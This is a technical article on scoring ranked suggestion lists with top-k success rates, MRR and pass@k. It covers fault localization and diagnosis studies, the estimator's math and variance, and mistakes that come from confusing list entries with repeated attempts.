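# Pass@k as a score for ranked suggestions: what top-k success rates show and what they hide

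## Ranked suggestions and how they are scored

A language model can answer a question with a candidate list, which is a set of distinct suggestions ordered from most to least likely to be right. Programmers get such lists when they ask which lines of code might contain a bug, and doctors get them when they ask which diseases might fit a patient's symptoms. Researchers commonly score a list by checking whether a correct candidate appears among its first k entries, where k is a small number such as 1, 3 or 5. Some papers call this score pass@k, but the name comes from a different measurement, in which a model tries the same problem k separate times.

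Many studies that use such scores concern fault localization, which means finding the part of a program that causes a failure. Suppose a 20-line function fails a test. A programmer gives a model the code and the failing test and asks for the five lines most likely to contain the bug, with the likeliest first. The model lists lines 14, 6, 11, 17 and 3, and the bug is on line 11.

The first-hit rank is the position of the first correct candidate, which is 3 here, and the usual scores can all be computed from it. Top-1 accuracy is the share of problems whose first candidate is correct. Line 14 is wrong, so this function counts as 0. The top-k success rate is the share of problems with a correct candidate among the first k. Line 11 is correct and ranked third, so the function counts as 1 in both the top-3 and top-5 rates. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the first-hit rank, or 1/3 here. Mean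 reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average reciprocal rank over all problems, with 0 for problems that have no correct candidate.

*A self-learning scientific agent for X-ray diffraction* (2026), which scores a system for identifying crystal structures, illustrates the averages with four samples. The correct structure is first in one list, second in another, and missing from the other two. Top-1 accuracy is then 25%, the top-3 and top-5 success rates are both 50%, and MRR is 37.5%.

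Models also return lists that are empty, too short or full of repeats, so a study needs rules for scoring them. *CLEW* (2026), which traces failures from log messages back to the responsible functions, treats a missing or invalid answer as an empty list, counts a repeated function once, and scores a short list as it stands. A model that offers two names when five would count is not directly penalized, but it has fewer chances of a hit.

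### The same form outside debugging

A doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis draws up a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, before deciding on treatment. Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025), in *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, wanted medical models to answer in the same way, partly because a clinician may rely too heavily on a single confident answer that is wrong. They converted multiple-choice exam questions into open ones and asked models for a ranked list of answers. They scored the lists by MRR and by list accuracy, which is 1 if the correct answer appears anywhere in the list. List accuracy is therefore a top-k success rate in which k is the number of answers the model wrote. Most models wrote two to five, but MedGemma 4B, a small medical model from Google, averaged 95. When the prompt also told it to reason step by step,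 it averaged more than 480, with many repeated items. Because k isn't fixed, two models with the same list accuracy may have had very different numbers of chances to include the correct answer.

When a large online service fails, engineers have to find which part caused the failure. Such a service often consists of dozens of small programs that call one another, and the one that triggers the alert may not be the one at fault. *GALA* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a service that looks slow only because another service it depends on is short of processor time. The paper's system, GALA+, therefore ranks the running components by how likely each is to be the origin. On 90 faults that experimenters planted in a demonstration web shop, it ranked the true origin first in 67 cases (74.44%) and among the first three in 89 (98.89%), with an MRR of 0.854. According to *LLM4Log*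 (2026), a review of language models for log analysis, this kind of diagnosis typically produces a ranked list of suspects.

The candidates can also be the steps in the log of a failed task that several AI agents worked on in turn. The goal is to find the step where the run went wrong. In *StepFinder*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) define this as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. As with lines of code, a ranking succeeds if the right step is among the first k.

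### Where the order comes from

Classical fault localization techniques give each line, function or file a suspiciousness score and then sort by score, as Rezaalipour and Furia (2023) describe in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization in Python Programs*. Parts more likely to have caused the failure should score higher. The most common family of techniques computes the score from test coverage. Each failing test that runs a line raises its score, and each passing test that runs it lowers the score. The resulting list covers every line that the tests run, so it can be very long in a real project. The programmer is supposed to read down from the top until they find the fault. Rezaalipour and Furia concede that real debugging is seldom so orderly, and that seeing one faulty line may not be enough to understand the bug. They still use measures that assume this reading order because practically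 all earlier work uses them and no realistic alternative is easy to compute.

A neural network can also supply the scores. *Where's the Bug?* (2025) attaches a trained probe to a language model to rank every line in the input.

The other way is to ask a language model to write the list. For its baseline, *FLARE* (2026) prompts a model for ten line numbers, the most suspicious first. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SemLoc*, ask for up to five. These entries need not have scores, and their order is the order in which the model wrote them. A written list may also leave out the faulty line, which then has no rank, and the problem counts as a failure at every k. *Improving Debugging in Verification-Aware Languages Through Automated Fault Localization* (2026) therefore reports not only top-k success rates but also how often the faulty line appears anywhere in the model's ranking and how often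 the model returns no lines.

One example in *SemLoc* is a short function for computing softmax, which turns a set of numbers into probabilities. The function adds the largest input to every value when it should subtract it, so large inputs overflow, although small ones still give the right answer. Two of the four tests pass and two fail, but all four run the same lines, so a coverage-based technique gives those lines the same suspiciousness score and cannot rank one above another. Finding the bug requires looking at the values or reading the code. Yang and colleagues' language model ranked the faulty line first and the line after it second.

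Zhu and colleagues had to score both kinds of list with the same measure. Their own network scores every step of a failed run, while they prompted GPT-4o, the language model they compared it with, for its three most likely steps. On the 126 automatically generated failures in their test set, the network's top-3 success rate was 60.31% and GPT-4o's was 28.57%. GPT-4o is an old model by now, so the gap is weak evidence about current ones. The comparison could not have gone beyond k = 3 because GPT-4o's lists ended there, although the network's ranking would have supported any k up to the length of the run.

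### One measure, many names

The top-k success rate has several names. *CLEW* uses Acc@K, as do Zhu and colleagues. Tian and colleagues write AC@1 and AC@3, and *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), which scores a model's hypotheses about faults in cloud systems, uses A@k. *Bug-Report-Driven Fault Localization* (2026), an industrial study at ABB Robotics, gives both "Top-k Accuracy" and "Hit@k" as names for it.

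Other studies of fault localization report a number of bugs instead of a share. Rezaalipour and Furia use L@n for the number of their 135 Python bugs that a technique places within the first n positions. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations* (2018) uses E_inspect@n, a count out of 357 Java faults. *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers programs by beginners, calls its count Top-N. Dividing any of these counts by the total number of bugs gives a top-k success rate, so the difference is harmless as long as the reader knows the total.

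Recall@K can differ from the top-k success rate when a problem has more than one correct answer. In *CLEW* it is the fraction of a problem's correct functions that appear in the first K entries, so a list with one of four correct functions scores a quarter, although it counts as a full success by the top-k measure. *Evaluating AST-Derived Knowledge Graph Retrieval for AIOps Incident Diagnosis in Apache Kafka* (2026) also reports Recall@K, but each of its queries has exactly one correct line, so the fraction can only be 0 or 1 and Recall@K is the same as the top-k success rate.

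The name pass@k can mislead because it refers to two different measurements. The established one is the probability that a model produces at least one correct solution within k attempts, where each attempt is a separate run with one output. *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2024) gives this definition and traces it to work on code generation by Kulal and colleagues (2019) and Chen and colleagues (2021). The average of this probability over problems is sampled pass@k, which researchers estimate by running the model at least k times on each problem and counting the correct outputs. *Natural Language Summarization Enables Multi-Repository Bug Localization by LLMs in Microservice Architectures* (Rafiei Oskooei, Bozoglan and colleagues, 2025) uses the name differently. Its system reads a bug report and returns one ranked list of files, and its Pass@k is the proportion of reports with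 at least one correct file in the first k results. The paper's Pass@10 of 0.82 is therefore a top-10 success rate.

In bug finding, as in code writing, k can count repeated attempts rather than places in a list. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) sent each bug to a model 13 times with the same prompt. Each reply was a set of lines and counted as correct only if it matched the full set of faulty lines. The study's Pass@k is the estimated chance that at least one of k such replies is correct. Its Top@k is the share of bugs for which at least one of the first k calls succeeded, so "top" refers to the order of the calls, not the order of a list. For Gemini-2.5-Flash on 163 small Java bugs, Top@5 was 65.03% and Pass@5 was 65.59%, about as close as expected for two estimates of nearly the same quantity.

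Papers sometimes mix the two meanings of pass@k within a page. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) defines pass@k by whether one of the "top k generated candidates" is correct, but then estimates it from repeated samples, which are not ranked. *Cogito, ergo sum* (2025), a paper about code generation, goes further and explains pass@k as a measure for recommendation systems, with k as the length of the recommended list. The repeated-attempts formula depends only on the number of outputs and how many are correct, so the order of a list does not affect the result.

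| Name in the study | What k counts | Result | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, Hit@k | entries in one list | share of problems | *FLARE*, *Bug-Report-Driven Fault Localization* |
| Acc@K, AC@k, A@k | entries in one list | share of problems | *CLEW*, Zhu and colleagues, Tian and colleagues, *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* |
| L@n, E_inspect@n, Top-N | entries in one list | number of bugs | Rezaalipour and Furia, *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations*, *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models* |
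| Recall@K, one correct target | entries in one list | share of problems | *Evaluating AST-Derived Knowledge Graph Retrieval for AIOps Incident Diagnosis in Apache Kafka* |
| Pass@k | entries in one list | share of problems | Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues |
| Pass@k | separate attempts | average probability | *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* |
| Pass@k, Top@k | separate attempts | average probability, share of problems | *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* |

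The two uses of pass@k matter because the same score supports different conclusions in each. Suppose the pass@5 for the 20-line function is 1. If the score describes a list, the model ran once and named five different lines, a quarter of the function, and one of them was the faulty line. If it describes attempts, the model ran five times and at least one run named the faulty line, though several runs may have named the same line. A list also shows the programmer which line the model ranked first, while five separate answers have no ranking unless someone adds one. A reader who interprets a score for ranked suggestions as if it came from code generation, or the reverse, can therefore misjudge both what the model did and how much work is left for the programmer.

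## How pass@k works for repeated attempts

Pass@k for repeated attempts began as a search through a ranked list of programs. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) built a system that turned pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in ordinary English, into working C++. For each line of pseudocode, a translation model produced 100 candidate lines of code, each with a probability. Choosing one candidate per line gives a complete program, and multiplying their probabilities gives the program's score.

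The system tried complete programs in descending order of score. In each trial, it compiled one program and ran it on the public tests, sample inputs and outputs that the system could see. The search ended when a program passed all of them or after B trials. The system then submitted one program, which also had to pass hidden tests. Kulal and colleagues reported the "success rate at B", the share of test examples solved within B trials. Submitting the top-ranked program without search solved 25.6%. Their best method, which also used compiler errors to steer the search, solved 44.7% within 100 trials.

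Zhong, Stern and Klein (2020) used the same data in *Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation* and called the score at 100 trials "top-100 accuracy". The name suits a ranked search, but success at B in the original system required more than a correct program among the first B. If a wrong program passed the public tests, the search stopped there, and a correct program further down didn't count.

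*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) measured success over repeated attempts without ranking them. It introduced Codex, an OpenAI model for writing Python, and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with unit tests. Codex attempted each problem many times independently from the same prompt, and an attempt counted as correct if it passed the tests. The 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100.

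### Estimating the score

The obvious way to measure pass@5 is to run the model five times on each problem and count the problems with at least one success. Each problem then contributes either 0 or 1, and another five runs could easily give a different total. Chen and colleagues instead ran the model 200 times per problem and used all 200 results to estimate pass@k for values of k up to 100.

Let n be the number of attempts on a problem, c the number that are correct, and k the number of attempts that the score should describe, which can be at most n. The estimate for that problem is

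1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The denominator counts all the groups of k attempts that one could pick from the n. The numerator counts the groups that contain only failures. If there are fewer than k failures, no such group exists and the estimate is 1. Averaging the estimates over all problems gives sampled pass@k.

Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a problem and 3 are correct. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five attempts, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain only failures. The estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%.

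To see why this formula is right, let p be the probability that a single attempt is correct. Then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the true pass@k for the problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Any group of k attempts chosen from the n before seeing the results has the same probability of all failing, so the expected share of all-failure groups is also (1 − p)^k. Overlap between the groups doesn't change this, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values even when the terms are related.

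Chen and colleagues prove the same result algebraically. The number of correct attempts follows a binomial distribution, so the expected share of all-failure groups is the sum, over i from 0 to n − k, of

[C(n − i, k) / C(n, k)] × C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)

The three counting terms simplify to C(n − k, i). Taking (1 − p)^k outside the sum leaves the total probability of a binomial distribution with n − k attempts, which is 1. The estimator is therefore unbiased, meaning that it averages out to the true pass@k over many repetitions of the whole experiment.

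A simpler but biased formula substitutes c/n for p in the expression for the true value, giving 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. With 3 correct attempts out of 10, this plug-in formula gives a pass@5 of 83.2%. If p is 0.3, that figure is correct and the unbiased estimator's 91.7% is too high. But a model with p = 0.3 won't get exactly 3 out of 10 every time.

| Correct attempts out of 10 | How often this happens if p = 0.3 | Unbiased estimate of pass@5 | Plug-in estimate of pass@5 |
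|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 12.1% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| 2 | 23.3% | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| 3 | 26.7% | 91.7% | 83.2% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 97.6% | 92.2% |
| 5 | 10.3% | 99.6% | 96.9% |
| 6 or more | 4.7% | 100% | at least 99.0% |

The unbiased estimates average 83.2% when weighted by how often each result occurs, while the plug-in estimates average 76.0%. The plug-in estimate falls further when c is low by chance than it rises when c is high, because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises. Chen and colleagues also explain the bias by noting that the plug-in formula gives the chance of success when one draws k times from the n attempts, putting each one back before the next draw. The same failure can then be drawn more than once, whereas the unbiased estimator uses k different attempts.

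The bias shrinks as n grows, but Chen and colleagues found that some of it remains even when n is more than five times k. A team using the plug-in formula could therefore raise its score just by running the same model more times.

### What the measure assumes

The formula requires every attempt to be an independent draw from one fixed distribution. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that, for AI agents, this requires the model, the software around it and the starting environment to stay the same. An agent breaks the assumption if it reads the error message from its first attempt before making a second. A single candidate list also breaks it, because the model chooses the entries to be different from one another.

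Repeated attempts also require an automatic way to tell whether an attempt is correct. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that knows the unit tests pick the best of k attempts. A user without such tests may not be able to find the one that works. Errors in the check matter more as k grows. If a weak set of tests accepts a wrong program 2% of the time, a model that never solves the problem has an 87% chance of appearing to solve it within 100 attempts.

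In mathematics, the check usually covers only the final answer, so a correct answer reached by bad reasoning counts as a success. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) describes a variant, CoT-Pass@k, that also requires a language model to approve the reasoning. The score therefore depends on the judge, and the paper cites tests in which leading models accepted up to half of a set of solutions with correct answers but invalid reasoning.

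Finally, pass@k gives full credit for any success, however rare or lucky. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing gets at least one of five attempts right 76% of the time. *INFUSER* (2026), which studies a method for training reasoning models, therefore leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparison. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at k = 32 because flawed reasoning is more likely to reach the right answer by chance when k is very large.

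### Why pass@1 does not determine pass@5

Two models can have the same average pass@1 and very different pass@5. Suppose the first model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. Its pass@1 and pass@5 are both 50%, because extra attempts change nothing. The second model has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. Its pass@1 is also 50%, but it fails all five attempts on only 1 problem in 32, so its pass@5 is 96.9%.

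This is why researchers have to calculate pass@k for each problem before averaging, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) does when it writes the score as the mean of 1 − (1 − p)^k over problems. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems that Codex solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The average of their pass@5 values is 54%, but putting the average probability, 0.358, into the formula gives 89%. The second calculation treats the problems as equally hard, which overstates pass@k whenever k is above 1 and difficulty varies.

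A change to a model can affect pass@1 and pass@k differently. Milletarì and Kundu compared a version of the model Qwen-3.8-27b before and after further training by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The tasks came from five simulated business settings with about 100 tasks each. Training raised pass@1 in every setting, by between 3.9 and 14.5 percentage points. At k = 5 the overall difference was no longer statistically significant, and at k = 20 it had almost disappeared. They interpret this to mean that training mainly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes do.

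Reinforcement learning can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256, as Zhou (2026) describes in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*. In Zhou's explanation, the losses come mainly from problems that the original model rarely solves, with a success probability between roughly 0.002 and 0.1. During training, the model makes a small group of attempts at each problem, eight in Zhou's experiments. For a problem with a success probability of 0.01, about 92% of these groups contain no correct attempt, so there is no correct solution to reinforce. Meanwhile, training on easier problems makes the model's answers less varied, and the rare correct solutions can disappear. Zhou trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and found this pattern of losses in all three training runs.

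*INFUSER* found that the effect depended on the subject. On four mathematics tests, its trained model stayed ahead of the original for every k up to 128. On BBEH, a test of general reasoning, the original caught up at k = 4. Results at a single k would not have shown this, so a comparison is more informative when it includes the whole pass@k curve.

### Why more attempts favour a higher temperature

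A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how random each choice is. At a low temperature, the model nearly always picks the most likely token, so repeated attempts tend to look alike. At a higher temperature, attempts vary more, but each one is more likely to be wrong.

Suppose a model attempts two problems. At a low temperature, it has a 0.9 probability of solving the first on each attempt and never solves the second. At a high temperature, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.05. The low temperature gives the better pass@1, 45% against 32.5%. With 100 attempts, the model still solves only the first problem at the low temperature but almost always solves both at the high temperature, so pass@100 is 50% at the low temperature and 99.7% at the high one.

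Chen and colleagues found this pattern in a version of Codex with 679 million parameters. The best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. They attribute the difference to the greater diversity of attempts at higher temperatures, since only one attempt has to be correct. The exact values are for one model from 2021, but the reasoning applies to any model whose attempts become more varied as its temperature rises. A paper's best pass@1 and best pass@100 may therefore come from different settings, in which case a user could not get both at once.

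### How precise the estimate is

The estimator is least precise when k equals n. All the attempts then form a single group, and the estimate for each problem can only be 0 or 1. More attempts help because the estimate then averages over many groups. Milletarì and Kundu give the exact variance for one problem. With q = 1 − p, it is the sum over r, from 1 to k, of

w(r) × (q^(2k − r) − q^(2k))

where w(r) is the probability that two randomly chosen groups of k attempts have exactly r attempts in common. When n equals k, every group is the same group and the variance is at its largest. When n is much larger than k, two groups seldom share many attempts and the variance is small.

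For a problem whose true pass@5 is 50%, the standard error of the estimate (the typical size of its random error) is 50 percentage points with 5 attempts and 22 points with 20. On a test of 30 such problems, the same increase in attempts reduces the standard error of the average from about 9 points to 4. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends making at least two to four times k attempts per problem. For MBPP, a coding test with 974 problems, it puts the worst-case 95% margin of error at 1.4 or 2.0 points, depending on the setting. With the same number of attempts per problem, a 30-problem mathematics contest would have margins almost six times as wide.

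Because p is unknown, researchers substitute c/n for it in the variance formula. Milletarì and Kundu warn that this fails when every attempt has the same result. If all n attempts fail, the estimate and its standard error are both zero, as if the model could never solve the problem. But a model that solves a problem with probability 0.005 per attempt, like Codex on the hardest of the three examples, will fail 200 times in a row more than a third of the time.

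Extra attempts also can't make up for a small number of problems if the aim is to predict performance on new ones. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each and estimated the average success rate. The standard error was 2.5 points when they treated the 400 results as separate tasks, but 7.3 points when they accounted for there being only 20 tasks.

### The case for a Bayesian score

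*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should stop ranking models by pass@k because the rankings are too unstable when attempts are few. It proposes estimating each problem's success probability, p, with Bayesian statistics, which combines a starting assumption with the observed results. The simplest version starts by treating all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After c correct attempts out of n, the estimate is (c + 1)/(n + 2), so three successes in 10 attempts give 33% and no successes in 10 give 8%. The model's score is the average of these estimates over all problems, reported with a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability. The paper advises against naming a winner when two models' intervals overlap.

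The first test of the method used 11 simulated models with known true success rates. Two of these had average rates of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions. After 80 attempts per question, the method put those two in the right order 83.7% of the time. Reaching about 95% took 199 attempts per question, far more than most evaluations make.

The main experiments tested real models on four mathematics contests, with 80 attempts per question. For 11 of the models, they measured how many attempts it took for the ranking to match the final one and stay that way. On HMMT'25, the Bayesian score needed 44.2 attempts on average, and the best of pass@2, pass@4 and pass@8 needed 69.5. On BrUMO'25, they needed 27.1 and 48.5. On AIME'25, even the Bayesian ranking did not reliably settle within 80 attempts, and with 20 models, none of the four contests gave a stable ranking.

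The comparison is weaker evidence against pass@k than it looks, because the final ranking used as the standard was based on average accuracy over the 80 attempts, which is pass@1. The experiment shows how quickly each score recovers a pass@1 ranking, which favors a score designed to estimate pass@1. A correct pass@8 ranking would count as an error if one model beat another with eight attempts but lost to it with one, as happens in Zhou's results.

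The faster convergence also doesn't depend on the Bayesian method. Hariri and colleagues prove that, with their simplest starting assumption, their score always ranks models in the same order as average accuracy. The method adds the credible interval and the option of using results from an earlier version of a model as the starting assumption. In their simulations, using earlier results improved rankings when there were few new attempts, but too much old data made rankings worse later on. They note that the intervals cover only the randomness of a limited number of attempts and can't correct for a biased set of questions.

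This is a good reason to report average accuracy with an interval and leave out pass@k if someone wants to know which model is more often right the first time. It doesn't apply to someone who can run a model eight times and check every result, because that person needs pass@8. The paper's software also calculates credible intervals for pass@k.

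## What changes when the k candidates form one ranked list

Five independent attempts at the same bug may repeat one another, and their order means nothing. A ranked list of five lines is instead a single answer, in which the model chooses each entry in light of those it has already written.

*Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Fokkens and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of getting small Qwen3 models to produce several solutions to a school-level mathematics problem. The model either solved the problem five times independently or wrote several different solutions in a single reply. Solutions written together repeated each other less. For Qwen3-8B, 64.1% of the arithmetic steps in a set were distinct, against 34.7% for separate attempts. Part of that difference comes from set size, because the single replies held about three usable solutions and the separate attempts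 about four, and a smaller set has less room for repeats. But size can't explain the result of a third condition, in which the model saw its earlier solutions and added one at a time. It produced almost five usable solutions, and 79.8% of the steps were distinct. *GuidedSampling* (2025) reported a more extreme case of repetition, in which a small Llama model used an average of 2.75 different concepts in 100 attempts at a coding problem.

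Different solutions can still give the same answer. When Qwen3-4B wrote its solutions together in the mathematics experiment, they reached an average of 1.04 distinct final answers, and at least one was correct for 91% of problems. When it wrote them in separate attempts, the figures were 1.13 and 95%. The solutions written together probably did worse because the model reasoned once before writing them all, so one mistake in the reasoning could spoil the whole set. Every entry in a list of suspicious lines is a different answer, but all five lines may still rest on the same misreading of the code.

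A candidate's rank also depends on which other candidates are in the list. For example, the final step of *SieveFL* (2026), a fault localization system, puts all the remaining suspects into one prompt and asks the model to weigh them together before ranking them.

If only one line is faulty and each entry is a different line, at most one entry can be correct, so the chance that the list includes the faulty line is the sum of the entries' chances. Five entries with a 20% chance each are therefore certain to include it, while five independent attempts with a 20% chance each include a correct answer only 67.2% of the time, because all five can be wrong.

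### A list that follows the model's own probabilities

In the 20-line function, the bug is on line 11. Suppose that a model asked for one line names line 14 with probability 0.45, line 11 with 0.30, line 6 with 0.15, line 17 with 0.06 and line 3 with 0.04. Ranking the lines by probability puts the faulty line second, so top-1 success is 0 and top-2 success is 1. With independent samples, pass@1 is 30%, pass@2 is 51%, and pass@5 is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83.2%, so five samples still miss the faulty line about one time in six.

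The difference is larger when the model gives the right line a low probability. Suppose the probabilities are 0.60 for line 14, 0.20 for line 6, 0.10 for line 17, 0.05 for line 11 and 0.03 for line 3, and the other 15 lines share the remaining 0.02 equally. Line 11, the right line, now ranks fourth, so top-5 success is 1, but pass@5 is 22.6%. Most attempts name line 14, and five attempts cover about 2.5 different lines on average. The model would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of naming line 11 at least once.

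Independent attempts can also do better than a ranked list. If five wrong lines have a probability of 0.17 each and the faulty line, line 11, has 0.15, then line 11 ranks sixth and a list of five leaves it out, while five independent attempts find it 55.6% of the time.

| Probability of naming line 11 in one attempt | Its rank | Top-1 success | Top-2 success | Top-5 success | Sampled pass@1 | Sampled pass@5 |
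|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 30% | 83.2% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5% | 22.6% |
| 0.15 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15% | 55.6% |

No formula converts one score into the other, because pass@k depends only on how probable the correct line is, while the line's rank depends on how many other lines are more probable. The correct line, with a probability of 0.30, ranks second here. If line 14 had a probability of only 0.25, the correct line would rank first, but pass@5 would still be 83.2%.

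If the probabilities are accurate, meaning that lines given a probability of 0.30 are faulty 30% of the time, a list of the k most probable lines succeeds at least as often on average as k attempts, because some attempts repeat the same line. But real lists may not follow these probabilities. A model may rank a line second that it would rarely name if asked for only one, so a study has to measure top-k success from actual lists rather than infer it from repeated single answers.

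### The estimator returns the score of a shuffled list

The pass@k estimator doesn't depend on the order of the candidates, so it can misstate top-1 success for a ranked list. With n = 10 entries and c = 1 correct entry, it gives a pass@1 of 1 − 9/10, or 10%, wherever the correct entry is ranked. The true top-1 success is 1 if that entry is first and 0 if it is last.

The pass@k estimator averages over every group of k entries in the list. Shuffling the list at random makes each group equally likely to fill the first k places, so the estimator gives the expected top-k success of the shuffled list, which is its chance level. With one correct entry in ten, this is k/10, so pass@5 is 50%.

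The length of the list then affects the score even at k = 1. If the model lists five entries and only the first is correct, the formula gives a pass@1 of 20%. Adding five more wrong entries lowers the score to 10%, although the first suggestion hasn't changed. The formula agrees with the ordinary measure only at k = n, where both depend on whether the correct entry is anywhere in the list. If every list has ten entries and at most one can be correct, a pass@1 that is exactly a tenth of pass@10 suggests that someone has mistakenly treated the entries as attempts.

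In *Beyond Pass@k*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a similar misuse, which they call a "category error". The code behind their benchmark for coding agents ran an agent once, then used the number of unit tests as n in the pass@k formula and the number that passed as c. A program that passed 4 of 10 tests got a pass@5 of 97.6%, and one that passed 2 of 5 got 100%, even though both programs had failed. Unit tests are not separate attempts because they all check the same program, just as the entries of a list all come from the same answer.

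Most of the paper's evidence is simulated. In a simulation of three agents on ten tasks, the misused formula gave pass@5 scores between 0.96 and 0.98, while the correct calculation from eight complete runs gave scores between 0 and 0.13. The size of the gap depends on the simulation's settings. The faulty code was in the team's own benchmark, so the result is little evidence of how common the mistake is elsewhere.

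The same thing could happen with real software. In a small trial, an agent tried to fix five reported problems in an astronomy library and fixed one. One of its failed patches passed 644 of 646 hidden tests, but the two it failed were the only ones that checked the requested change. Putting the test counts for all five patches into the formula would give an average pass@5 of about 96%, although the agent solved only 20% of the tasks.

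As a replacement, Jiang and colleagues propose reliability@k, which applies the formula to complete, independent runs, the original use of pass@k. The name is unfortunate because the score still gives full credit for a single success. An agent that succeeds in four of eight runs has a reliability@5 of 100%, because any five of those runs must include at least one success.

### Why a consistent model gains little from more attempts

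*Large Language Models for Fault Localization* measured how much repeated attempts help when a model looks for bugs in Java code. It tested GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on two datasets. HumanEval-Java has 163 bugs that people planted in small correct programs, and Defects4J has 395 real faults from open-source projects. Each model answered 13 times per bug, and an answer counted as correct only if it gave exactly the faulty lines.

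All calls used a temperature of 0, but the answers still varied. To measure the variation, the study compared every pair of the 13 answers to a bug and calculated the consistency rate, which is the share of pairs that named the same lines. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* uses essentially the same statistic to check whether a model writes the same logical formula in each of five runs.

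| Model, on HumanEval-Java | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Gain in points | Median consistency rate | Bugs with more than one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 46.0% | 51.4% | 5.4 | 100% | 42.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 | 100% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 37.7% | 50.2% | 12.5 | 71.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 52.9% | 68.7% | 15.8 | 71.8% | 65.0% |

GPT-4.1 mini gave the same answer all 13 times for 94 of the 163 bugs. For each of those bugs, the estimated pass@k is the same 0 or 1 at every k, so the whole gain of 5.4 points came from the other 69 bugs. Gemini-2.5-Flash gave more than one answer for 106 bugs, so it had more chances to find the right lines on a later call.

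Extra attempts help most when a model's usual answer is wrong and an occasional different one is right. For example, the median consistency rate of 71.8% corresponds to 56 matching pairs out of 78. With 13 answers, that can only happen if 11 are the same and the other two match each other. If the 11 are wrong and the two are right, the estimated pass@1 for that bug is 15.4%, but pass@10 is 96.2%. If the 11 are right, pass@1 is already 84.6%, so extra attempts can add at most 15.4 percentage points.

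Variation among wrong answers is useless, and the Defects4J results show a lot of it. Given only the source code, without a bug report, DeepSeek-V3 produced an average of 5.5 different answers per bug over the 13 calls, but its pass@1 was 1.3% and its pass@10 was 2.9%. The gap between the two scores also doesn't by itself measure quality. On HumanEval-Java, prompting GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step lowered its median consistency to 84.6%, and its pass@10 was then 12.9 points higher than its pass@1. But both scores had fallen, pass@1 to 22.4% and pass@10 to 35.3%.

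These figures probably understate what repeated attempts could achieve, since a temperature of 0 suppresses most of the variety that makes repeating worthwhile. They also don't show how well a ranked list would do. The study justifies its choice of k = 5 and k = 10 with earlier findings that programmers rarely inspect more than five suggested fixes and will review ten at most. Those findings are about suggestions that differ from one another. GPT-4.1 mini produced an average of 1.7 different answers in 13 calls on HumanEval-Java, so a programmer who read ten of its replies would usually see one or two ideas, repeated. Asking the same model for ten ranked suggestions would have been a different test, which could also have shown whether the right lines were its second choice on the bugs where it always gave the same wrong answer.

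### Comparing one system's attempts with another's list

*Location is Key* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an older study of hardware bugs, reports both designs in the same table. It trained a model called LiK to find the faulty line in short programs written in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. LiK ran 20 times on each of 102 test cases, with an estimated pass@1 of 93.4% and pass@5 of 94.1%. The study compared it with Strider, an earlier tool that simulates a circuit and traces wrong output signals back to the lines that could have caused them. Strider always returns the same list for the same input, so repeated attempts would be pointless. Its hit rate, the share of cases in which the faulty line appeared anywhere in the list, was 58.8%. Strider returned no list for another 19.6% of cases, and counting all of those as hits gives an upper limit of 78.4%.

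Strider listed 6.67 lines on average and LiK named one, so the comparison favoured Strider. This doesn't undermine the main result, that LiK's single line was right more often than Strider's whole list contained the right one, but it makes the size of the difference much less meaningful. Strider's top-1 accuracy would have been the natural counterpart to LiK's pass@1, because both describe a single suggestion, but the paper doesn't report it. Nothing in Strider's output corresponds to pass@5.

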